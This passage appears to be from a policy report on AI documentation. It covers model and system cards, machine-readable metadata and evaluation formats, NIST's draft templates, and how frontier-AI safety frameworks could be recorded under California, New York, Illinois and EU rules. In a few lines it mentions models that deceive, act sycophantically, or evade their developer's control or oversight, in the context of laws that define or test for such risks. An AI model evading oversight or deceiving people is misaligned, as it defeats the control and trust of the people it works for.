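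Bhat and colleagues thought that developers were treating documentation as an afterthought, so they built DocML to encourage earlier documentation. DocML is an add-on for JupyterLab, a program in which data scientists write code and notes side by side. It shows a model card's sections next to the code, explains each one when the author points at it, links to good examples, and warns of empty sections before the author exports the card. It also connects parts of the card to the code they describe.

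Sixteen people experienced with such notebooks took part in a test, eight with DocML and eight without. Each received a notebook and an incomplete model card that contradicted the notebook in three places. They had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and improve the documentation, then another 20 to build a new model and update the card.

Three of the eight people with DocML added something about ethics, such as the model's use of race as an input, compared with none of the eight without it. The difference is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. If the tool had no effect and three of the sixteen people were going to write about ethics anyway, there would be a 10% chance that all three were in the DocML group.

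DocML did more to keep the card and the notebook consistent. Most people without it corrected the card but left the matching notes in the notebook unchanged. Most people with it avoided this problem because DocML keeps the text in one place and displays it in both. It didn't help them notice the planted errors, however. The group with DocML fixed nine out of a possible 24, and the group without it fixed ten.

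The researchers had told both groups about model cards beforehand, so the test can't show how well the prompts would work on someone who had never heard of model cards. It also can't show how well the prompts would work after the first hour.

### The experiment that added cards

The correlations between documentation and downloads do not show which causes which, so Liang and colleagues ran an experiment. They picked 42 of the 5,000 most downloaded models, each with no card or a card of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee who co-wrote the paper then wrote a detailed card for each model. The cards averaged almost 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. The team uploaded 26 cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. It compared the models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after, and did the same for 92 similar models that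 received no new card.

The method is called difference-in-differences. The researchers first divided each model's weekly downloads by its own average before the change, so that a few giant models wouldn't swamp the rest. They then fitted this equation:

> downloads = β₀ + β₁ × (new card) + β₂ × (after) + β₃ × (new card × after)

Each item in brackets is 1 if true and 0 if not. β₁ measures any initial difference between the groups, β₂ measures whatever changed for everyone, such as a busy month on the site, and β₃ measures the extra change in the models that got a card.

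| Batch | Models with new cards | Change in their downloads | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week of 7 November | 26 | +2.2% | −1.5% to +5.9% |
| Week of 14 November | 16 | +29.0% | +10.6% to +47.5% |

The comparison models in the earlier batch rose by 2.4%, so the new cards appear to have made no difference there. In the later batch, the comparison models did not change significantly, and the new cards appear to have made a large difference.

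This design gives better evidence of causation than a correlation does. The researchers decided when the cards appeared, so a rise in downloads can't have prompted a developer to write one, and the comparison group controls for site-wide swings. If downloads in the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, β₃ is the effect of the card. But with so few models, a single model becoming popular that month could change the result substantially, and the results from the two batches are inconsistent.

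Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch. This is unconvincing because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models were subject to the same holiday. Adding a card may increase downloads, but by an unknown amount. Liang and colleagues call for larger randomised studies.

Even a clear result on downloads would not have answered the more important question of whether cards prevent misuse. A longer card gives search tools more text to match, so downloads could rise without anyone reading about the model's limits. An effective card will also sometimes persuade a reader not to download the model. To learn whether cards prevent misuse, researchers would have to watch people choose between models with and without cards. Downloads don't apply to safety frameworks, so a comparable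 test would measure whether readers find a company's commitment faster, or understand it correctly more often, with a structured record than with the PDF.

### From model cards to system cards

Developers of the most capable models now publish documents quite different from the one- or two-page model card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed, partly because of pledges to government. In July 2023, Google and other leading companies promised the White House that they would publish a report on every major release more powerful than the existing state of the art. According to the terms quoted in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), the reports were to cover safety evaluations, including tests for dangerous capabilities, significant limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The nine sections of a model card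 already had a place for fairness and limitations, but there was no separate section for tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

Many companies call the longer documents system cards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that companies also often use "model card" for the same kind of document, and that documents with either title discuss both the model and the system.

Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the documentation of five frontier models in late 2025 and found that the developers emphasised different things.

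| Model | What stands out in its documentation |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 (Google) | Training data, architecture, sustainability, safety evaluations |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | Refusals, resistance to attack, dual-use risks |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Environmental footprint, safeguards, fine-tuning, critical risks |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Outside red-teaming, biological and cyber risks, deception, sycophancy |
| Claude 4.5 (Anthropic) | Risks from autonomous action, alignment, interpretability, model welfare |

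These documents cover much more than the 2018 cards, including the risks that safety frameworks address, but they are no easier to compare.

Mamirov and colleagues also scored 50 models automatically. Their program searched the web for evidence on each of 23 topics, and three language models voted on whether the information was detailed, superficial or absent. This cost less than three dollars in total. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, and most other developers scored less than 60%. Since the program also accepted blog posts and technical reports, a high score means that a company has disclosed the information somewhere, not that its model card is complete. Language models made every judgement, so small differences between companies mean little. The paper recommends a core of 20 to 30 fields, which developers would publish as JSON alongside their prose.

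### Late and missing cards

The timing of a frontier model's card matters as well as its existence, because people can't use a safety report published weeks after the release to decide whether to use the model in the meantime.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best-documented case. Google released it without a card on 25 March 2025, claiming that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* pointed out that the announcement never used the word "safety", and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had published system cards with their releases. On 2 April a spokesperson told *Fortune* that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared two weeks later, dated 16 April. In it, the company promised a detailed technical report once per model family, after the 2.5 series became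 generally available.

Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was six pages long. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who called the card "meager" and complained that it lacked key results, such as those from red-teaming. He thought Google either hadn't finished its testing or had decided to withhold the results until a full release. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

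The argument then moved to who had tested the model. According to PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information*, Google updated the card on 28 April to mention outside testers but didn't name them. PauseAI campaigns against the companies concerned, so its timeline is partisan, but the card's date and Google's statements support its main points. A longer report seems to have followed in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed PauseAI's *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind that accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports the company's reply that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute was among Gemini 2.5's testers.

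Much of this dispute was about when deployment begins. Google called the model a "preview", although the public could use it and Google was offering it to American college students. The card was three weeks late if deployment begins when the public gets access, but early if it begins when a company drops the word "preview". The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public gets access, and to publish its safety reports on a set timetable.

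Other companies had similar lapses around the same time. OpenAI released Deep Research weeks before publishing its system card. It published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", although it also said that GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4o, for which it had published safety results. Meta published a card for Llama 4, but it was about as short as Google's. xAI released Grok 4 without one. A count of cards would record Meta as a success and xAI as a failure, and would miss the delays at Google and OpenAI unless it also included dates.

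Some of the frameworks allow such gaps. Of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues graded, Anthropic scored highest for openness about test results, at 77%, because it committed to sharing summaries with the public, governments and its own staff. OpenAI scored 64%. It promised to publish information "for major deployments", which lets it decide whether a release like GPT-4.1 is major. Google DeepMind scored 43% and made no commitment to publish evaluation results, so when the Gemini card was late, outsiders had to rely on its pledges to governments instead of its framework.

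By late 2025, all five developers that Mamirov and colleagues reviewed, including xAI, had published some documentation for their latest models. Chae and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act and California's frontier AI law both require developers to disclose safety risks, mainly for models whose training computation exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in California. Most models on Hugging Face fall far below both, and for those a card remains voluntary.

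## How model and dataset documentation became machine-readable

A Hugging Face model card is mostly prose, but it begins with a short block of metadata. The site's software reads this block, which consists of named values between two rows of dashes. Developers fill in some of these values far more reliably than they write about a model's limits.

### The block at the top of a Hugging Face card

The block is in YAML, a plain-text format that does much the same job as JSON with less punctuation. Here is one for an invented model that sorts film reviews into good and bad:

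```yaml
---
license: apache-2.0
language: en
pipeline_tag: text-classification
library_name: transformers
datasets:
  - example-lab/film-reviews
base_model: example-lab/small-model
---
```

Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, part of the site's documentation, explains how the site uses these fields.

| Field | What the site does with it |
|---|---|
| `license` | Shows the licence on the model's page and lets visitors filter by it |
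| `pipeline_tag` (the model's task) | Lets visitors filter by task, and decides which demonstration box appears on the page |
| `datasets` | Links to the training datasets and lets visitors filter by them |
| `base_model` | Shows which model the author started from and lets visitors find others derived from it |
| `new_version` (not in the example) | Links to the newest version of the model |

A developer who leaves out a model's task may lose every visitor who filters by task, but loses nothing on the site by leaving out its limitations, because no filter or button uses that information.

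The metadata also takes less work to fill in. The site's editor has a menu of common licences and completes many other entries as the author types. Many code libraries add metadata when a developer uploads a model. For models built with the popular Transformers library, the site works out the task from a settings file, though settings files don't record what people shouldn't use the model for.

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, a program found a licence for 73% of the models, training datasets for 39% and technical limitations for 17%. It found no intended use, ethical consideration or performance metric for any of them, probably because it could not extract those details from prose. People who rely on such software miss these details even when developers have written them down.

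Metadata that is filled in automatically can also be wrong. Hugging Face used to assume that any model with a certain settings file used the Transformers library if it detected no other library, but stopped doing so for models created after August 2024. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models, notes that the site gave every model older than a certain day that day's date as its creation date, so the field is complete and correctly formatted but wrong for all of those models.

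The licence field has a fixed list of values, but a developer whose licence isn't on it can enter `other`, then give the licence's name and a link to its text. Software can still sort the common licences, and no developer has to enter a wrong value.

### Test results as data

Developers can also put test scores in the metadata. The original format recorded the task, the dataset, the measure, the score and where the score came from. A newer format, which Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* labels a work in progress, keeps scores in separate files and requires only the benchmark (a standard test), the task within it and the score. Hugging Face then displays the score on the model's page and on the benchmark's leaderboard. EvalEval, a group of AI evaluation researchers, explains that each benchmark must come with a file describing how to run it, so that others can reproduce the scores.

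The format's useful new feature is its record of who made each claim. Anyone can propose a score for somebody else's model, and the site marks it "community" until the model's owner accepts it. A score gets a "verified" badge only if it carries a cryptographic token showing that the test ran on Hugging Face's own service. A record of a safety framework would similarly need to distinguish a developer's own entry from an outsider's reading of the PDF.

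Even with three required values, an entry can be ambiguous. In the documentation's examples, the score on one benchmark is 20.90 and on another 0.412. The first is presumably a percentage and the second a fraction, but neither entry gives a unit. Software that compared the raw numbers would score the first model about fifty times higher than the second.

Many results never reach Hugging Face in this form because researchers publish them in papers, on leaderboards or in the logs of testing programs. Batzner, Nelaturu and Stachura (2026) introduced Every Eval Ever, a JSON schema for results from any of these sources. By June 2026 its shared database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, drawn from 31 evaluation formats. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, contributors can leave fields blank, and a validator checks each submission before it enters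 the database. Converters translate the output of three widely used testing programs into the schema. Allowing blanks lets the database accept more results, but comparisons sometimes lack the settings needed to explain a difference.

### Google's toolkit, software inventories and Croissant

Hugging Face's metadata serves one website. Other formats are meant to travel between organisations.

| Format | Maintainer | Start of its AI coverage | Some of its fields |
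|---|---|---|---|
| Model Card Toolkit | Google | First release, 2020 | `model_details`, `model_parameters`, `quantitative_analysis`, `considerations` |
| CycloneDX | OWASP, a software security foundation | Version 1.5, 2023 | `modelParameters`, `quantitativeAnalysis`, `considerations` |
| SPDX | Linux Foundation | Version 3.0, 2024 | `typeOfModel`, `informationAboutTraining`, `limitation`, `safetyRiskAssessment` |
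| Croissant | MLCommons, an industry and research consortium | Version 1.0, 2024 | `distribution`, `recordSet`, `field` |

Google's Model Card Toolkit is a code library that stores a model card as structured data and generates a readable page from it. It keeps the main idea of the 2018 proposal, results broken down by group, in a form that software can use. Each performance result has separate fields for the measure, the value, the group it applies to, and the bounds of the confidence interval. The parts that record people's judgement are less structured. An ethical consideration, for example, has two free-text fields, one for a name and one for a mitigation strategy.

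CycloneDX and SPDX began as formats for a software bill of materials, a list of the components inside a program. If one component turns out to have a security hole, a company can search its lists to find every product that contains it. Both formats later gained fields for AI models and datasets. CycloneDX's model card section follows the Google toolkit closely, down to the pair of slots for ethical considerations, as in this invented fragment:

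```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "Model A",
  "modelCard": {
    "considerations": {
      "technicalLimitations": ["Tested only in English"],
      "ethicalConsiderations": [
        {
          "name": "Help with cyberattacks",
          "mitigationStrategy": "A filter blocks requests for working exploits."
        }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

SPDX takes a stricter line on risk. Its `safetyRiskAssessment` field accepts one of four values: serious, high, medium or low. That makes a thousand models easy to sort, but the label alone doesn't tell a reader which tests or threats the assessor had in mind. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* found something for a field of that name in just under 10% of models. (The researchers generated these inventories themselves, so the number is no evidence that developers publish them.)

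Croissant describes datasets using schema.org, a vocabulary that search engines already read, and adds a description of each dataset's files and their columns. Machine learning software can use that description to load the data without custom code, so dataset makers have an immediate reason to supply it. Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML, three large dataset repositories, all provide Croissant descriptions, mostly generated automatically. The questions that Gebru and colleagues cared about most, such as consent and likely bias, are mainly covered by an optional extension for responsible AI, and people still have to write the answers.

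### NIST's draft templates

The most detailed attempt at a general standard comes from NIST, the American standards agency. In July 2026 it issued *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (NIST AI 300-1; Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) as an initial public draft, and took comments until 16 September. NIST plans to submit the final version to the international standards process. Use is voluntary, so fields marked "required" are required only of developers who want to claim that they follow the template.

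The dataset template has seven top-level "root" fields and the model template has eight. NIST kept both templates loose so that they would suit any organisation, and added a stricter "default profile" for each, with dozens of subfields. For models, the two levels compare as follows.

| Root field | Base template | Default profile |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Optional | Recommended |
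| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Required if outsiders can use the model under set terms, otherwise recommended |
| Design | Optional | Recommended |
| Training | Optional | Recommended |
| Evaluation | Optional | Recommended |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Recommended |
| Governance | Recommended | Recommended |

The dataset template is similar but has a "composition and provenance" field in place of design and training. This field is recommended in the base template and required in the default profile.

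The default model profile requires very little. A record needs a short description, enough detail to identify the model, and a version number for the document. If outsiders can use the model under a licence, the record also needs the licence terms and any credits the licence requires. It must include a retirement date if the developer has set one. Test results are only recommended, so a company could omit all of them and its record would still conform.

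The default profile requires a risk analysis for a dataset if the public record already links it or similar datasets to harm. It only recommends the same analysis for a model that the public record links to harm. The draft does not explain this difference, which may be an oversight.

Amironesei and Dunietz advise organisations to publish both a human-readable and a machine-readable version of their documentation, though one document can serve as both. The human-readable version helps people make decisions, especially those without a technical background, and the machine-readable version supports searching and analysis. When information can't be fully structured, they suggest putting free text under a broad labelled field such as "intended use". This compromise is realistic because a program could at least collect every developer's statement of intended use in one place for people to read.

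The draft does nothing more to make documentation machine-readable. A field may contain free text, fixed values, links, subfields or a mix of these, and the templates have hardly any controlled vocabularies, so two developers could both conform while one writes "cyber offence" and the other "hacking uplift". The annex reserved for a machine-readable example is empty and marked as under consideration for the final version.

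A formal schema would have helped NIST too, because a validator would have caught some of the errors in its default model profile. The numbering jumps from 1.3 to 1.5 and from 1.7 to 1.9, several cross-references lead to the wrong entry, and the row for the document's version number has its designation and description swapped. Such slips are normal in a first draft, and a human reader can work out what NIST meant.

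Some of the draft's smaller provisions would suit safety frameworks. The draft gives each document a version number separate from the model's, because a developer may correct the document without changing the model. Anything presented as current should match the latest version of the model, and a document that includes information from after release should give the date of its last update. Amironesei and Dunietz also acknowledge that detailed test results can help an attacker as well as a customer, and that longer documents are harder to keep up to date.

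#### How profiles extend the templates

Anyone may write a profile, which adapts the templates to a particular setting, such as medicine, a level of risk, or a country with its own rules. A profile can add fields and subfields, make an optional field recommended or required, set conditions for when a field applies, and specify what a good answer contains. It can't contradict the base template or remove any of its requirements, so any record that conforms to a profile also conforms to the base template.

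For example, suppose a profile for frontier models requires a subfield called "cyberattack tests", under Evaluation, for every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The profile must also require Evaluation for those models, because a developer can't fill in part of an absent field. If the profile instead required the subfield only when a developer chose to fill in Evaluation, a developer with embarrassing cyberattack results could leave out the whole section and still conform to the profile.

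Recommended fields don't count towards conformity, although an organisation that certifies documents can treat them as required. Anyone claiming conformity has to name either the base template or a specific profile. Naming the profile matters because two groups could write rival profiles for frontier models that had little in common beyond the eight root fields, and readers would then learn almost nothing from "conforms to NIST".

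#### Why whole systems are outside the draft

NIST limits the draft to datasets and models, and defines a model narrowly as its architecture and parameters (the numbers it learned in training). The draft therefore doesn't cover the surrounding system, such as a filter that checks a chatbot's answers before users see them. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that documentation of whole systems is less mature. They also found no principled way to include some of the surrounding parts without including everything else, and they asked reviewers for ideas. They think much of the guidance would still work for a model with its filters, after some adaptation.

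NIST's definition of a model is reasonable for a general standard, but it excludes much of what safety frameworks cover. When OpenAI promises to hold back a model until safeguards reduce the risk enough, many of the possible safeguards are filters, account checks and monitoring, which fall outside the definition. Security around the model's parameters does too. A frontier profile could add fields for these things, but the standard it builds on would still define a model without them.

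### Formats for hazards and safety tests

*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), from the software company Red Hat, focused on documenting AI systems. It observed that most system cards are PDFs or web pages, that very few follow a structured schema, and that no schema had become standard. It proposed a "hazard-aware" system card with a JSON schema that defines its contents. The card describes the system's parts, lists known hazards with the probability of each, and records the safeguard against each hazard and the problems that each version fixed.

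Every hazard gets an identifier, modeled on the CVE numbers that security researchers use for software flaws. In the paper's made-up example, users of a health chatbot discover they can get dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The developers register the problem as ASH-2025-0142, strengthen a filter and the chatbot's instructions, and publish version 1.3 of the card with the hazard, the fix and the date. A customer can then see which version has the fix. But the link to the full incident report is internal, so an outsider would have to trust the developers' account.

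Much of the card would come from the tools that build the software, which already store the version numbers, test results and filter settings. A script would combine these into a data file and a web page. The same data could produce a fuller card for staff and a shorter one for the public.

Other software can then act on the card. For instance, a company could automatically block a release if the card names no security contact, lists a hazard with no information on mitigation, or shows an older version of a filter than the last release had. The weak point is that no central body issues the hazard identifiers. Each developer would number its own hazards, which Sidhpurwala and colleagues admit could lead to overlapping numbers and misinformation. They have published sample code and a schema, but the paper reports no use outside Red Hat and no trial of whether the cards help anyone.

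MLCommons, which maintains Croissant, also has a format for describing safety tests, the AI Safety Test Specification Schema, which accompanied version 0.5 of its safety benchmark. The schema covers a test's identity and purpose, including its hazards and languages; its data, including who labelled the answers; how to run and score it; and its revision history. MLCommons describes the schema as a fill-in-the-blanks template, which makes it closer to a datasheet than to a schema that software can enforce. The content would still help readers of safety frameworks, because a commitment such as "We will test for cyberattack skills" is much more informative if it refers to a numbered test with a published method than if the company can choose any test when the time comes.

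### Where a promise would go

Together, these formats can record what a dataset contains, how a model scored, which hazards a system has and how a test works. Suppose Example Lab wanted to use one of them to record its promise to test each new frontier model for cyberattack ability before employees use it. The lab could enter the wording in several places, for example as a mitigation strategy in CycloneDX or as a description of company policy in NIST's governance field.

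Example Lab's promise is hard to record in these formats because they describe existing datasets, models, systems or tests, and the promise is about models the lab has yet to build. NIST's base template requires only the field that identifies the model, and the lab's next model doesn't have a name. Copying the promise onto every existing model's card would only create several copies to update when the policy changes.

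The formats also lack separate fields for a promise's condition, action, deadline and strength of wording. NIST's default model profile comes closest, with fields for a planned retirement date, how the developer will announce updates, and the "conditions and procedures" under which it will withdraw a model. Those fields exist because people who build products on a model need to know how long it will be available. But apart from the date, the answers can be free text. A validator would accept either "We will give six months' notice" or "we may withdraw the model at any time" in the withdrawal field.

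Red Hat's release checks contain conditions and actions, such as blocking a release if a hazard has no mitigation. But the rule is in the software of whoever reads the card. The card supplies facts to that rule, and a customer's rule doesn't commit the developer to anything.

Rewriting statements in a stricter form can also change their meaning. In *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025) rewrote the contents of 20 model cards and datasheets in three standard styles that engineers use to specify what a product must do. One style, EARS, allows only the verb "shall", so a card's statement that a model has 1.3 billion parameters became a requirement that it "shall" have them, and a datasheet's "believed to be more representative" lost its caution. A second style, which also allows "should" and "may", could preserve that caution.

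Peng and colleagues were stricter about actual promises. One datasheet said that its creators had no list of errors yet but would make one "as necessary". They counted the first half of that sentence as relevant and the second half as irrelevant, because nothing guaranteed that the creators would make the list. This rule is sensible for engineers who need to know what a dataset offers today, but it would exclude most of a safety framework, because frameworks consist mainly of promises.

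A licence or test score is right or wrong as soon as someone records it, but Example Lab can't keep or break its promise until it builds another model, perhaps a year later and under a revised policy. To check the promise then, a reader would need the wording in force at the time, the date employees first used the model, and a link to the test report.

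## Choosing the users and legal duties the format must serve

An auditor would need old wording, dates and test reports to check Example Lab's promise, but a hospital that buys access to the model would mainly want to know whether the framework covers that model. The designers of a format should therefore decide who will use it and write down the questions each group must be able to answer from a record before they choose any fields.

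The designers can also use the list of questions to keep the format short, by dropping any proposed field that doesn't help to answer one of them. Every field takes up somebody's time, as Fabris and colleagues found with datasheets.

### Ten questions from five groups

| Who asks | Question | What the record must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 1. Does the framework address every topic the law requires? | The legal topic that each passage addresses |
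| Regulator | 2. Did the company publish its latest major change on time, and why did it make the change? | Dates of the change and of publication, and the stated reason |
| Regulator | 3. What has the company blacked out, and on what ground? | A marker for each redaction, with its ground |
| Auditor | 4. Which version applied on the day the company released this model? | Start and end dates for each version |
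| Auditor | 5. What must happen before staff use a new model widely, and who approves it? | Trigger, action, deadline and approving role |
| Auditor | 6. Where is the evidence that it happened? | Links to test reports and model cards |
| Researcher | 7. Which companies promise to test for cyberattack skills before internal use, and which say only that they may? | Risk, action, timing and strength of wording |
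| Researcher | 8. Which promises has a company weakened or removed since its last version? | An identifier that stays with a promise across versions |
| Customer | 9. Does the framework cover the model we are buying? | Scope, by model name or by training computation |
| Compliance staff | 10. Which promises fall due before our next release, and whose job is each one? | Timing, and the person responsible |

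Example Lab's six-field record from earlier would answer only question 7. Answering question 10 requires employees' names, which a company won't want to publish, so its compliance staff would keep a fuller copy in-house. Red Hat proposed the same split between public and internal copies for its system cards.

The designers should test their questions with regulators and auditors before building the format. Gebru and colleagues had to reword their questions about datasets after watching product teams answer them, and a first list of questions for safety frameworks would probably need rewording too.

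### What California requires in a framework

Some fields belong in the format because a law requires the information. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the best source for these fields because it lists the topics a framework must cover.

The law applies to developers in two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must have a framework. A company that has published a framework voluntarily for years could therefore come under this duty one January because of the previous year's revenue. The record for its framework should state which laws the company wrote the document to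 satisfy, and from what date.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets out ten topics, which the left-hand column paraphrases.

| The framework must describe how the developer... | What a record could hold |
|---|---|
| 1. Incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice | Name and edition of each standard, and where the framework uses it |
| 2. Defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Each threshold, its risk and tier, and the method of testing |
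| 3. Applies mitigations based on those assessments | Each safeguard, linked to the threshold that triggers it |
| 4. Reviews assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house | The decision concerned, the reviewer and the timing |
| 5. Uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards | What outsiders assess, and at what stage |
| 6. Revisits and updates the framework | Events that trigger an update, and the test for when a modified model needs a new public report |
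| 7. Secures the weights (parameters) of unreleased models | Security practices, and whether they cover insiders as well as outsiders |
| 8. Identifies and responds to critical safety incidents | How staff recognise an incident, and what they do next |
| 9. Governs itself so that all of this happens | The roles responsible |
| 10. Assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models | Tests and safeguards for internal use, including against a model that gets around oversight |

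The statute requires a developer to describe only how it "approaches" each topic, so even "We do not use outside assessors" arguably describes an approach to the fifth topic. The format should be equally lenient, requiring an entry for all ten topics but accepting `not_stated` and leaving regulators to decide whether the answer is good enough.

Definitions need as much care as topics. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to third parties, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A public preview would presumably count, so if the law had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, it would have settled much of the argument over that model. Use by a company's own staff isn't deployment, and the law covers it separately in the fourth and tenth topics. The law doesn't define what it means to use a model "extensively" within the company, so a record needs the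 developer's own definition.

The definition of catastrophic risk has two required parts. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Future of Privacy Forum's otherwise useful guide, *California’s SB 53*, lists the scale of harm and the kinds of conduct as if they were alternatives. On that reading, a cyberattack of any size by an unsupervised model would qualify. Designers should take definitions from the statute and keep its wording next to any shorter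 label.

### Reviews, redactions and penalties

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". A developer that reviews its framework and changes nothing has complied, so a record needs both the date of the last review and the date of the last change.

After a material change to its framework, the company has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. A change can take effect weeks before the public sees it, and an auditor examining a model released in between would need both the effective date and the publication date. The law doesn't define "material". The record could list every change and let the company mark those it considers material, so that others can dispute its judgment.

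Developers may redact a published framework where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The format can use these five grounds as a controlled vocabulary for redaction reasons.

Suppose Example Lab blacks out the name and settings of a filter that blocks hacking requests. Its record would mark that field `redacted`, give `cybersecurity` as the reason, and describe the missing text as "details of one filter". If the format had no `redacted` marker, software would read the field as `not_stated`, and the lab would appear to have promised no safeguard. The marker also makes it harder for a company to leave a field blank and later claim that it was protecting a secret.

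Large developers send risk summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts these summaries from public records requests. The framework's public record can therefore give the schedule for sending them but not their contents. Reports on newly deployed models are public. A developer may put the required information in a model card or system card, so the framework's record can link to that card.

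*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, report an incident, or comply with its own framework, or that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance. Only the Attorney General can bring the case. Private parties can't sue over noncompliance, as the National Law Review points out.

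The ban on misleading statements covers more than the framework itself, so a company could violate it by publishing a machine-readable record that changes "may test" to "will test". The law does excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Even so, the company's lawyers will probably want every entry to include the source sentence, and the record to state that the framework's prose prevails wherever the two differ.

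### How New York, Illinois and the EU compare

In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law, after California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized", and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that Illinois borrowed many of its core obligations from the other two. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (2026).

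In the EU, by contrast, the AI Act imposes the duties, and a company that signs the accompanying voluntary Code of Practice is presumed to comply. The European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026 (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026).

| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code, safety chapter |
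|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Law since January 2026 | Law from January 2027 | Law from January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 | Voluntary, but backed by the AI Act |
| Framework | Publish it, cover ten topics, review it yearly | Adopt one | Publish it and update it yearly | Justify the criteria for accepting each tier of risk |
| Disclosure about models | Public report before or at release | Public report | Public report before release | Disclosures at named steps of development |
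| Reports to authorities | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; summaries of internal-use risk | Incidents; a disclosure statement | Incidents within 72 hours, or 24 for imminent danger; a disclosure statement | Documents, when the AI Office demands them |
| Outside checks | Describe any use of third parties | No compulsory audit | Yearly independent audit | The AI Office may run its own evaluations |

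California's law sets no file format or template, although the legislature's findings in the same act call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". A company must publish its framework "clearly and conspicuously" on its website, and a PDF is enough. According to Martino Lena, the EU Code lets companies decide how to describe what they disclose. Latham & Watkins lists no format requirement among the duties the American laws share. However, the offices that collect disclosure statements in New York and Illinois may issue a form with set fields.

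The American state laws are similar enough to share one core set of fields, with deadlines and audits recorded separately for each state. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that EU rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any state law. A format that allowed only the catastrophic risks in California's law would therefore be too narrow for the EU.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the Illinois audits as the first that any state has required. They will give auditors a legal reason to read frameworks closely, but may not leave them free to criticize the frameworks bluntly. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. A panel advising California's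 governor has suggested that officials might assign auditors, so that companies no longer choose their own. A record that links to an audit should therefore name whoever appointed the auditor.

These laws will change. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits, incident reports within 72 hours and the ability to shut models down. SB 53 passed the next year without any of these requirements. Illinois has since enacted the audits and the 72-hour deadline. In November 2026 the California governor's panel recommended that developers of large systems show that they can shut a model down, that California cut its own deadline for reporting incidents to 48 hours, and that the state set baseline standards. However, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would override some state laws on risk disclosure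 and incident reporting.

If the designers built California's ten topics into the structure of the format, an amendment to the state's law could force every company to redo its records. It would be safer to record what each company promises and keep a separate table showing which passages are relevant to which legal clauses. When a law changes, somebody can then replace the table without changing the records.

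### A public list of judgement calls

A company can address every topic on a legal list without disclosing its most important decisions. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life at which its developer has to make a value judgement. Companies would place each decision in the taxonomy, along with the principles behind it. The Office could then compare decisions across companies and ask about the outliers, but it wouldn't tell companies what to decide.

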